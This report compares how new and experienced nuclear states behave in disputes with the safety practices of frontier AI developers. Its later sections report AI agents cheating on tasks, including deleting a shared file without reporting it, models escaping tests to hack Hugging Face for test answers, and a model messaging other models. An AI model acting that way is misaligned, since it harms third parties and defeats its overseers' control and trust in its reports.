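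The evidence is better for what North Korea learned from other countries. Bell and Miller cite North Korean officials who said that the fates of Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Qaddafi in Libya showed the danger of disarming. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 gave Kim another example of what can happen to a country without nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller also suggest that North Korea may have learned that its weapons can win diplomatic concessions and weaken the US alliance with South Korea.

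These lessons give Kim good reasons to keep his weapons but do not make him safer to confront. Akhtar cites an estimate of about 50 North Korean warheads, compared with more than 5,000 for the United States. Bell and Miller argue that such a gap strengthens the incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Kim could therefore avoid provoking a war with Washington and still plan to fire early if he thought one had begun.

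## Statistical studies of new and experienced nuclear states, 2009 to 2026

North Korea's record, like most single cases, can be read as evidence for or against nuclear learning. Researchers try to avoid this ambiguity with statistical studies that count disputes across all nuclear states and compare them with those of other countries. Several such studies appeared in 2009, and political scientists have argued about the results ever since, partly because the studies measure different things.

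### How such a study works

*Dyadic Models of Conflict*, an online textbook chapter, lists two requirements for studying conflict between pairs of countries, which researchers call dyads. One is a data set in which each row is a pair in a given year, such as India and Pakistan in 1995. The other is a statistical model that estimates the probability of conflict from each pair's characteristics.

Researchers usually study militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Some look at whether a dispute began. Others look at whether the target of a dispute reciprocated, meaning that it responded with a threat or force of its own. The models also control for factors such as distance, military power, trade and democracy. Without these controls, nuclear states might look violent only because many are large powers with old enemies.

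A test of nuclear learning needs two nuclear variables. Possession equals 1 if a state has nuclear weapons and 0 if it does not, and experience is the number of years it has had them. Here is a model with invented coefficients:

log-odds of a dispute = −3.00 + 0.60 × possession − 0.05 × years of possession

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of a dispute divided by the probability of no dispute. In this example, getting the bomb raises them by 0.60 at once and each further year lowers them by 0.05, so the two effects cancel out after 12 years.

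| Years with nuclear weapons (invented example) | Log-odds | Probability of a dispute that year |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons | −3.00 | 4.7% |
| 0 | −2.40 | 8.3% |
| 5 | −2.65 | 6.6% |
| 12 | −3.00 | 4.7% |
| 20 | −3.40 | 3.2% |
| 30 | −3.90 | 2.0% |

A state that acquired the bomb in 1964 would be more prone to disputes than before until 1976, and less prone to them afterwards.

This kind of model assumes that the log-odds fall by the same amount every year, so it would show a gradual decline even if a state had calmed down suddenly after a bad scare, as Cohen expects. To test his theory, a researcher would need to add a variable that marks the years after the scare. The coefficient on experience also reflects the effects of anything else that changed over time, such as better-protected missiles or a settled border.

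### Horowitz on answered challenges

The main statistical evidence for the hypothesis comes from *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz 2009), which examines how the length of time a state has had nuclear weapons affects militarized disputes. Horowitz found that acquiring the weapons makes a state significantly more likely to reciprocate challenges and its opponents significantly more likely to reciprocate the challenges it issues, but that the effect reverses over time. He used several statistical models and illustrative cases. According to *A Double-Edged Sword* (Sanaei 2021), he also controlled for the issue in dispute, since a government may respond more readily to a threat to its territory than to a quarrel over policy.

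This study tests the learning hypothesis more directly than most others, which record only whether a state has nuclear weapons. It also suggests that the newcomer's recklessness is only part of the early danger. The newcomer's opponents also become more willing to respond, perhaps because they do not yet know what the bomb has changed or because they refuse to be intimidated. Sagerstrom concludes from such work that established nuclear states have to adjust too.

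A state's rate of reciprocation can rise without an increase in fighting. Suppose a state faces ten challenges in the decade before it gets the bomb and answers four, then faces six in the next decade and answers three. Its rate of reciprocation has risen from 40 to 50 percent, but the number of two-sided confrontations has fallen from four to three.

The later decline might not reflect learning by the nuclear state either. If other governments learn to challenge it only over minor matters once it is experienced, it will respond less often because it has less reason to. Controlling for the type of issue removes some of this problem, but two territorial disputes can differ greatly in importance.

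Sanaei tried to solve the problem by modelling disputes in two stages, initiation and then reciprocation. The method requires a variable that affects only the first stage, and he used a shared land border. He found that the stages were related, so a study of reciprocation alone may be misleading. His choice of variable is debatable, because a government may well respond differently when the challenger's troops are just across the border.

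He also asked how the risk of unauthorized or accidental use affects behaviour. He scored each nuclear state from 0 to 5 on questions about its civil-military relations, turnover of government, warning systems, communications and need to react quickly. For the year 2000, Pakistan scored 5, India 2, and Britain and France 0. States with higher scores were less likely to face challenges, and less likely to reciprocate when challenged. Sanaei attributes this to their leaders' fear of losing control of their own weapons.

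If new nuclear states usually have weaker control over their weapons, this finding suggests the opposite of Horowitz's. Sanaei acknowledges that the scores are subjective, and the result may depend heavily on Pakistan, because no other state's score came near Pakistan's in 2000. Neither finding fits well with Pakistan's responses to Indian strikes in 2019 and 2025, when it had been a nuclear state for at least twenty years.

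### Disputes before and after the bomb

The political scientist James Fearon published a simpler comparison in Good Authority. He calculated how many disputes each nuclear state had per year before and after it acquired the bomb, using data for 1945 to 2001. The United States had no years without the bomb in that period, which left eight states to compare.

The rate fell in six of them: Britain, France, China, Israel, India and Pakistan. It rose in the Soviet Union and South Africa, but the Soviet figure for the years before the bomb covers only 1945 to 1948, when the Cold War was beginning. Counting only the disputes each state initiated gave the same pattern, perhaps slightly weaker.

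Fearon then controlled for economic size, lasting differences between countries, and changes that affected all countries in a given year. With these controls, states had about 0.5 fewer disputes per year when they had nuclear weapons. The result was close to significance only at the lenient 10 percent level, and he advised against putting much weight on it.

Fearon's comparison counts against the fear that the bomb generally makes states aggressive, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous early phase, because it averages all of a state's nuclear years together. A state with three disputes a year before the bomb, four a year during its first five nuclear years and two a year for the next twenty-five would have a nuclear average of about 2.3. It would count as one of his calmer states even though it went through the phase that the hypothesis predicts.

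The years before a state acquires nuclear weapons are also atypical, because its risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to the bomb. This is especially true of attacks over territory, according to the Rising Powers Initiative summary of Sobek, Foster and Robison's study. The balance of power shifts slowly while a weapons programme advances, so rivals have both time and a reason to settle old grievances by force before the programme is complete.

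Some of the decline that Fearon found may therefore reflect the end of this dangerous period before a state acquires the bomb. The same pattern could also be mistaken for learning. If a rivalry intensifies during the nuclear programme and takes some years to cool, the new nuclear state's first years with the bomb will be worse than its later ones even if no one has learned anything.

### The estimate of 2.7 million

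Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Disputes and war were more likely when only one state had them. When both had them, war was much less likely but the states took more risks in smaller disputes, and Rauchhaus concluded that the stability-instability paradox was real.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly more or less likely to fight a war with each other. They contrasted this with an earlier estimate that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to do so.

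An estimate that large is a warning sign of a problem statisticians call separation. If a data set contains no war between two nuclear states, the model fits best when the probability of such a war is zero. Zero probability is minus infinity on the log-odds scale, so the software keeps increasing the size of the estimated effect until it stops at some enormous number. The absence of wars is evidence, but it can't support a precise estimate.

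The standard remedy can fail too. For a simple two-by-two table, it amounts to adding half a case to each cell, so that none is empty. *Separation and Rare Events* uses Rauchhaus's data on war between nuclear powers to illustrate what can go wrong. Suppose there are 1,115 yearly observations of nuclear pairs with no wars, and 513,622 observations of non-nuclear pairs with 100 wars. The number of wars is invented. The corrected rates are:

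- nuclear pairs: 0.5 ÷ 1,116 = 0.045%
- non-nuclear pairs: 100.5 ÷ 513,623 = 0.020%

The correction has made the nuclear pairs look more than twice as likely to fight, although they fought no wars at all.

Bell and Miller also found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict, though not more war. They thought this was because nuclear states expand their interests after acquiring the bomb and so get into more disputes, not because weak states use the bomb to protect themselves while attacking stronger ones.

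Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, showed that this result depended on including every pair of states in the world and pooling them as if they were alike. Pakistan and India have fought over Kashmir since 1947, while most pairs of countries have never had anything to fight about. Comparing such different pairs can make the bomb appear to cause differences that existed before it.

In *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, Suh allowed for such differences and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to initiate disputes, and that other states, whether or not they had nuclear weapons, were less likely to target them. He suggests that a nuclear threat is more believable when a state is defending its own territory than when it is trying to take someone else's. His analysis weakens the claim that nuclear weapons generally embolden their owners. But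 because his result is an average, it could miss a temporary emboldening in the first few years.

### Do mature arsenals make disputes more common?

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a 2015 draft by Kroenig and Trager, compared only pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons. It found more disputes in pairs with well-developed forces than in pairs in which one side had only just begun to develop its own. If nuclear states learn caution, the pairs with well-developed forces should have had fewer. Kroenig and Trager called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland.

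They started with a mathematical model of two states that must decide whether to fight a conventional war and then whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. Let *p* be the first state's chance of winning a conventional war and *c* its cost. Let *b* be its chance of winning a nuclear war if it strikes first, and *C* the full cost of a nuclear war. If a victory is worth 1, the two options are worth:

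- conventional war: *p* − *c*
- nuclear first strike: *b* − *C*(1 − *b*)

With invented values of *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 and *C* = 5, a conventional war is worth 0.5. If the enemy's nuclear forces are secure and *b* is 0.3, a first strike is worth −3.2, so the state is not tempted to use nuclear weapons and can consider a conventional war. If the enemy's forces are vulnerable and *b* is 0.95, a first strike is worth 0.7. Both sides then expect any conventional war to turn nuclear, so neither starts one.

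The data included 624 yearly observations of nuclear pairs from 1950 to 1992, and 46 disputes. Stable pairs had disputes in 10 percent of years, compared with 4 percent for unstable pairs. After adding controls, Kroenig and Trager estimated that stability raised the probability of a dispute by 952 percent.

With all the controls set to their averages, the estimated probability was about 0.05 percent a year for an unstable pair (95 percent range from less than one in a billion to 0.4 percent) and 0.5 percent for a stable pair (from less than one in a million to 3.4 percent). The positive relationship held across the models, including one without the main nuclear rivals, but its size is highly uncertain.

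New nuclear states often lack the means to reach a distant rival, so many pairs of states start out unstable and become stable later. Kroenig and Trager's result therefore suggests that disputes may increase as arsenals mature. They count a minor threat the same as a war, though, so pairs with mature forces could have more disputes but fewer dangerous ones. They also assume in their model that both governments understand from the start how a conventional war could turn nuclear. New nuclear states may lack that understanding, as the learning hypothesis proposes.

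Experienced rivals may also fight in ways these data don't record. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual records and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in such conflict. Examples of indirect conflict in *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode with both researchers, include proxy wars, military aid to partner forces, covert action and cyber operations.

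Atwell and Logan think that earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflict. If rivals move from confronting each other to arming each other's enemies, a count of direct disputes will make them look more peaceful. They may have learned to avoid direct war, but their proxy wars still harm people in the countries where they are fought. The finding concerns possession of nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether indirect conflict grows with experience.

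### Comparing rivals with a blend of other rivals

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object to using the whole world as a comparison. A pooled study estimates what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb partly from pairs such as Botswana and Costa Rica. Bailo and Goldsmith instead use synthetic control, which combines a few other rivalries to match a nuclear pair's level of conflict before both states had the bomb. The estimated effect is the difference in conflict between the pair and this combination in later years.

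For India and Pakistan, the blend of other pairs was about 57 percent Egypt and Israel, 32 percent Greece and Turkey, and 11 percent Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. Actual conflict rose clearly above the blend after 1990, when Bailo and Goldsmith think Pakistan acquired the bomb. Conflict between China and India stayed close to its blend after 1988. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than its blend after 2006, but the data covered only four of those years.

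The result for India and Pakistan supports the idea of a dangerous early phase, with two reservations. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, so a blend made mostly from them was likely to stay calm whatever Pakistan did. The insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir also grew rapidly at about the time Pakistan got the bomb, and the method can't separate the effects of the two.

Bailo and Goldsmith had expected conflict to rise where the weaker state cares more about the dispute, because it can use the risk of nuclear war to make up for its weaker army. Pakistan's dispute with India over Kashmir fits this expectation, but North Korea, which should also have fitted, does not. They expected no rise between China and India because the disputed border had become less important to both.

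They also plotted three older rivalries that they could not analyze with the method. Conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union rose after 1945 but did not clearly jump again when the Soviet Union acquired the bomb. Chinese-Soviet conflict increased after China's first test and subsided about two decades later. This looks like the pattern the hypothesis predicts, except that the later conflict was not much worse than before 1949.

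### Why the question is hard to settle

Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so even large data sets cover few cases. Bailo and Goldsmith's data set has 566,221 yearly observations, but only 1,115 involve two nuclear states. These come from 44 pairs, 25 of which had no conflict. By their averages, the five most hostile pairs account for about 85 percent of the measured conflict, and India and Pakistan alone for about a quarter. Coding one rivalry differently can therefore change the overall result.

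Whether two nuclear states are counted as ever having fought a war can depend on how Kargil is coded. Bailo and Goldsmith treat it as a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths. *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* puts the minimum at 352, and objects that the standard summaries make Kargil look equivalent to the Iran-Iraq War.

Experience is also hard to separate from the passage of time. When the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the Soviet Union had been testing nuclear weapons for 40 years, Britain for 37, France for 29 and China for 25. If their disputes declined afterwards, the cause may have been what they had learned or the end of the Cold War. Sanaei included a variable for the years after 1988 partly for this reason.

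That helps with one large change but not with all the others. Every nuclear state gains one year of experience per calendar year. A researcher who looks only at nuclear years, and adjusts for each state's own average and for whatever affected all states in each calendar year, therefore cannot estimate a steady effect of experience. The evidence must come from the years before acquisition, or from an effect that is stronger in some years than in others. Fearon's model accounted for both states and years, but it estimated the effect of possession, not experience, and so largely avoided the problem.

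Disputes are also only a substitute for the risk of nuclear war, which is what people most want to know about. There have been at least two nuclear states since 1949, and they have not fought a nuclear war. If the risk had been a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for those 77 years would still have been about 46 percent. The record therefore can't show whether the world has become safe or has been moderately lucky, let alone how the risk changes with experience.

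It is also hard to choose the date when a state became nuclear, especially for North Korea. Colin Powell, then the American secretary of state, said in 2002 that it had had a couple of weapons for years. It first tested one in 2006, and a test in 2013 gave more convincing evidence that it had a warhead a missile could carry. Bailo and Goldsmith chose 2006 and checked other dates.

The table shows what the choice does to three of the states most often cited in the debate.

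| State | Start date | Years of experience at major crises | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949, first test | Suez threats: 7; first Berlin ultimatum: 9; Cuba: 13 | The worst crisis came after more than a decade of experience |
| Soviet Union | 1959, reliable missiles by Cohen's account | Suez and first Berlin ultimatum: before the start; Cuba: 3 | A short dangerous phase, then greater caution |
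| China | 1964, first test | Border fighting with the Soviet Union: 5 | An early crisis, then a calmer border |
| Pakistan | 1990, approximate first usable weapons | Kargil: 9; 2002 crisis: 12; Mumbai: 18; May 2025: 35 | Serious crises started late and continued |
| Pakistan | 1998, first tests | Kargil: 1; 2002 crisis: 4; Mumbai: 10; May 2025: 27 | Two early crises, with others long afterwards |

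The Soviet rows matter most for the hypothesis. In the invented model, the effect of having nuclear weapons reverses after 12 years. With a Soviet start date of 1949, the Cuban missile crisis falls just after the reversal and is evidence against learning, but with a start date of 1959 it looks like a typical mistake by a new nuclear state. Pakistan's crises continue long after the country should have become cautious under the model, whichever start date is used.

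There are good reasons for each definition. A first test is easy to date and shows rivals that a state has the bomb, but they may change their military plans only when it has a reliable missile. A fair comparison would choose one definition before looking at when the crises happened, apply it to every state, and then repeat the analysis with the others. If the early danger appeared under only one definition, it would be weak evidence for a general rule about new nuclear states.

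## Safety practices of established and newer AI developers, 2023 to 2026

There are only ten nuclear states to study, so it helps to check whether newcomers to another dangerous technology, frontier AI, behave the same way. Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the most capable level of their time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reached that level by the end of 2023. Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai followed in 2024 or 2025.

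For these companies, the three claims of the nuclear learning hypothesis become:

- Newer frontier developers are less careful than established ones.
- A developer becomes more careful mainly after a scare of its own.
- Newer developers do not simply copy the safety practices of established ones, so each has to learn for itself.

Horowitz, Cohen and other scholars developed the hypothesis about states, so applying it to companies is only an analogy. RAND's comparison between coded locks and AI safety is about how rival governments share safety methods, not whether new developers go through a dangerous phase.

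### Why companies might learn differently from states

An AI company can hire its rivals' staff, which a nuclear state can rarely do. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI years before he started xAI. Like mentoring, hiring can pass on unwritten knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee caution, since Anthropic and xAI have very different safety records.

AI companies also move much faster than nuclear states did. Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe seventeen years after the first American test, while OpenAI published a safety framework nine months after it released GPT-4. But this speed leaves less time to absorb each lesson. An AI developer may become inexperienced again every few months, whenever it trains a model that behaves differently from the last, as nuclear states did when they adopted new warning systems. Stanford HAI's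 *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment.

Many AI safety methods are public. A new developer can download a rival's safety framework or read how the rival tested a model for help with biological weapons, whereas Pakistan could not get the design of an American nuclear weapon lock. Lack of information is therefore unlikely to be the reason a new developer has no framework.

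If a model helped someone start a pandemic or permanently escaped its developer's control, the developer might never get to apply the lesson, as could happen to a state after a nuclear war. AI developers have more small failures to study than leaders of nuclear states do, but these may not resemble the most serious ones.

### How soon developers published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers promised to publish their own before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

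Each company's starting point in the table is its first widely recognized frontier-level model since GPT-4. The last column is based on the evidence about 2026 flagship models in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which includes evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | First frontier-level model | First safety framework | Months between | Published biological and cyber risk tests for its flagship? |
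|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | December 2023 | 9 | Yes, for GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 | Yes, for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | May 2024 | 5 | Yes, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly in a report on an earlier model |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, February 2024 | None by June 2026 | Over 27 | No, for Mistral Large 3 |
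| Meta | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | February 2025 | 7 | Yes, for Muse Spark |
| xAI | Grok-2, August 2024 | Draft in February 2025, full version in August | 6 to the draft, 12 to the full version | Yes, for Grok 4.1, but with no overall risk level |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | None by June 2026 | Over 17 | No, for V4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | None by June 2026 | Over 16 | No, for Qwen 3.5 Max |
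| Z.ai | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | None by June 2026 | Over 10 | No, for GLM-5, apart from a cyber capability score |

By this measure, the newer developers did not adopt safety frameworks faster. Meta and xAI took about as long as the first three companies, and the other four had published none. As with nuclear states, however, the result depends on the starting date. Counting from GPT-3 in June 2020 would give OpenAI a gap of 42 months, and counting from PaLM in April 2022 would give Google a gap of 25 months. Meta and xAI would then appear to have learned quickly from other companies' work.

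Treating Meta's and xAI's safety frameworks as a sign of learning would exaggerate how much the companies learned, because such frameworks did not exist before 2023. The two companies published theirs within about a week of each other, just before the Paris summit. The timing suggests that they published because of a public deadline more than because of a scare or admiration for Anthropic's example.

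The frameworks contain some evidence of vicarious learning. All five cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's section on biological and chemical weapons builds on outside research and expert advice. The section lists five steps towards such a weapon at which xAI's models must not give detailed help. But xAI describes no similar analysis for its other risks.

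### Signatures and legal duties

All of the nine developers except DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the Seoul commitments. Two of the seven signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, had not published a framework by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. It requires them to look for four risks in particular:

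- biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese companies took no public position.

These signatures are a poor guide to what companies do. Mistral signed both sets of commitments and got the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. Meta rejected the European code but published a fuller framework in April 2026 and tested Muse Spark for dangerous capabilities. Meta concluded that the model reached its "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

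California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it at least once a year. It must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, says the law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

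An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch". Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. That is only 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Each developer also writes the framework it must follow, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with California's frontier AI law, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic says it supported the law partly because it lets developers choose their own safety measures.

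### What outside reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. One of the experts was Robert Trager, who co-wrote the study of mature nuclear arsenals with Kroenig. The experts used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

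The scores for December 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
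| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

The three developers that reached the frontier first had the three highest scores both times, which supports the claim that newer developers are less careful. The gap also grew, because the top three's average stayed at about 2.3 while the average for the other five companies graded both times fell from about 1.1 to 0.8. If newcomers only needed time to improve, their scores should have been rising.

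Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in the same month, but reviewers thought practice had improved only at Meta. They praised Meta's analysis of how its models could cause harm but noted that its board has no power over model releases. xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, so the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

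Changes between the two editions may partly reflect changes in the index. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive was the only head of a graded company to sign it, although Z.ai has no safety framework.

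The index also rewards openness more than safety. The institute cannot verify what companies report and knows little about what they keep private, such as how well they protect their models from theft, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. This may affect Chinese developers most, because Chinese rules already require security assessments and government filings before some AI services go public. The institute suggests that these requirements may be one reason Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. However, none of China's binding national rules specifically addresses the extreme risks that safety frameworks are meant to cover.

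Even the leading developers had large gaps in their safety practices. None of the nine had run a trial on its 2026 flagship to measure how much the model helps people cause real-world harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside experts finished testing a model only after OpenAI's own staff had used it widely for some time. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a separate section on internal use. When xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.7 in September, it promised its "best-calibrated safeguards to date" in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

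### How often the models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tests how models behave, so its results depend much less on what companies publish. One of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running commands on a computer.

The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and researchers run each version five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

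The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
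| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Of 20 models, the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among those that cheated most. These results broadly fit the claim that newer developers are less careful.

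Google's results do not fit this pattern. DeepMind was founded in 2010, before OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It had published a safety framework more than two years earlier, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok 4.7 and almost eight times as often as Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. A company's age can't explain such a large difference between two of its own models. Training methods, model size or the attention each model received may matter more.

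Small differences in the table mean little. The 25 scenarios count equally, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are less than 4 percentage points apart. Grok 4.7's score of 50.9 percent is much harder to dismiss, because a model has to cheat in at least 13 scenarios to reach it.

Cheating on ordinary tasks is also only one kind of risk, and one that a safety framework may do little to prevent. Gray Swan separately tests how often attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons get past a model's safeguards. The rates were 1.4 and 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's model again did better than Google's, but by a smaller margin than in the cheating test.

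### Other explanations

Wealth might explain some, but not all, of the differences. Testing dangerous capabilities takes expensive experts and computers, so a lack of money may hold back DeepSeek or Z.ai. But Google is far richer than Anthropic and scored lower on both comparisons, and Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world. Z.ai scored higher than xAI in the index with much less money.

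The law has probably had more influence. The Future of Life Institute notes that all five developers with frameworks published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the European code requires developers to cover. These changes look like responses to outside requirements, which can change a company's written policies without changing what its leaders believe. The law explains less about the difference between Meta and xAI, since both are large American developers.

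Leadership fits that difference better than experience does. The reviewers noted that Meta took extreme risks more seriously after a change of leaders, and that Mistral's leaders play down such risks and sometimes dismiss them. Similarly, Mao's views may explain China's nuclear restraint better than its inexperience does. But the index partly grades what leaders say in public, so companies whose leaders express worry will tend to score higher.

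Competition is the explanation that fits the nuclear learning hypothesis least well, because it affects experienced developers as well as new ones. SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as twice as fast as comparable models at half the price, and a company trying to catch up has a reason to spend less time on safety. But the leading developers have loosened their safety commitments too. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), an article about the index, concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

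Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each made some commitment to pause if their models became too dangerous, and all four have since weakened or dropped it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky model without similar safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's framework, in 2026, replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

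The companies' reasoning resembles India's after its restraint towards Pakistan seemed to go unrewarded. A developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. The argument is serious, but it can lead even an experienced developer that understands the danger well to take more risk. New developers that copy the current frameworks will also adopt these exceptions.

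## What AI developers changed after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' computer systems while being tested for hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed its incident first, and the other three reported theirs over the next two months. The order of events gives a rough test of whether developers learn from other developers' scares or only from their own.

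### The incidents

In a typical test of this kind, a developer tells the model to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. To measure the model's full ability, the developer turns off the safeguards that stop customers from using it for hacking. The test is then safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The models were looking for the answers to their test. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

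The dates below come from the companies' own reports and, for Meta and Google, from press accounts.

| Developer | Event | Detection | Disclosure | Change announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid-July, after models began misusing internal systems in May | 19 July, after missed signs from late May | 21 July | Paused some training, extended monitoring to tests and set rules for stopping them |
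| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Paused tests, added automatic blocking and set rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September | Searched far more records and added new tests of model behaviour |
| Meta | No date in its August statement | No date in its August statement | 5 August | Promised an investigation and a report |
| Google | May | By July | 18 September | None in the press accounts |

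Except for the attack on Hugging Face, these incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, an outside security company that had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) reported that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case involved exactly the same fault as the earlier ones. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google show that all three companies relied on a supplier's environment without checking it well enough. Because the incidents share a cause, they are not independent evidence that the three companies were careless in the same way.

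Newer developers are mostly missing from the record. Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog follows these cases, had listed no incidents from SpaceXAI, Mistral or a Chinese developer by 10 October. Their tests may have been better contained, but a company that rarely tests its models for hacking ability, or never searches its records afterwards, would also have nothing to report.

### OpenAI and its missed warnings

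OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when a model left a message for other models on an internal system. Later that month a team noticed messages like this and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

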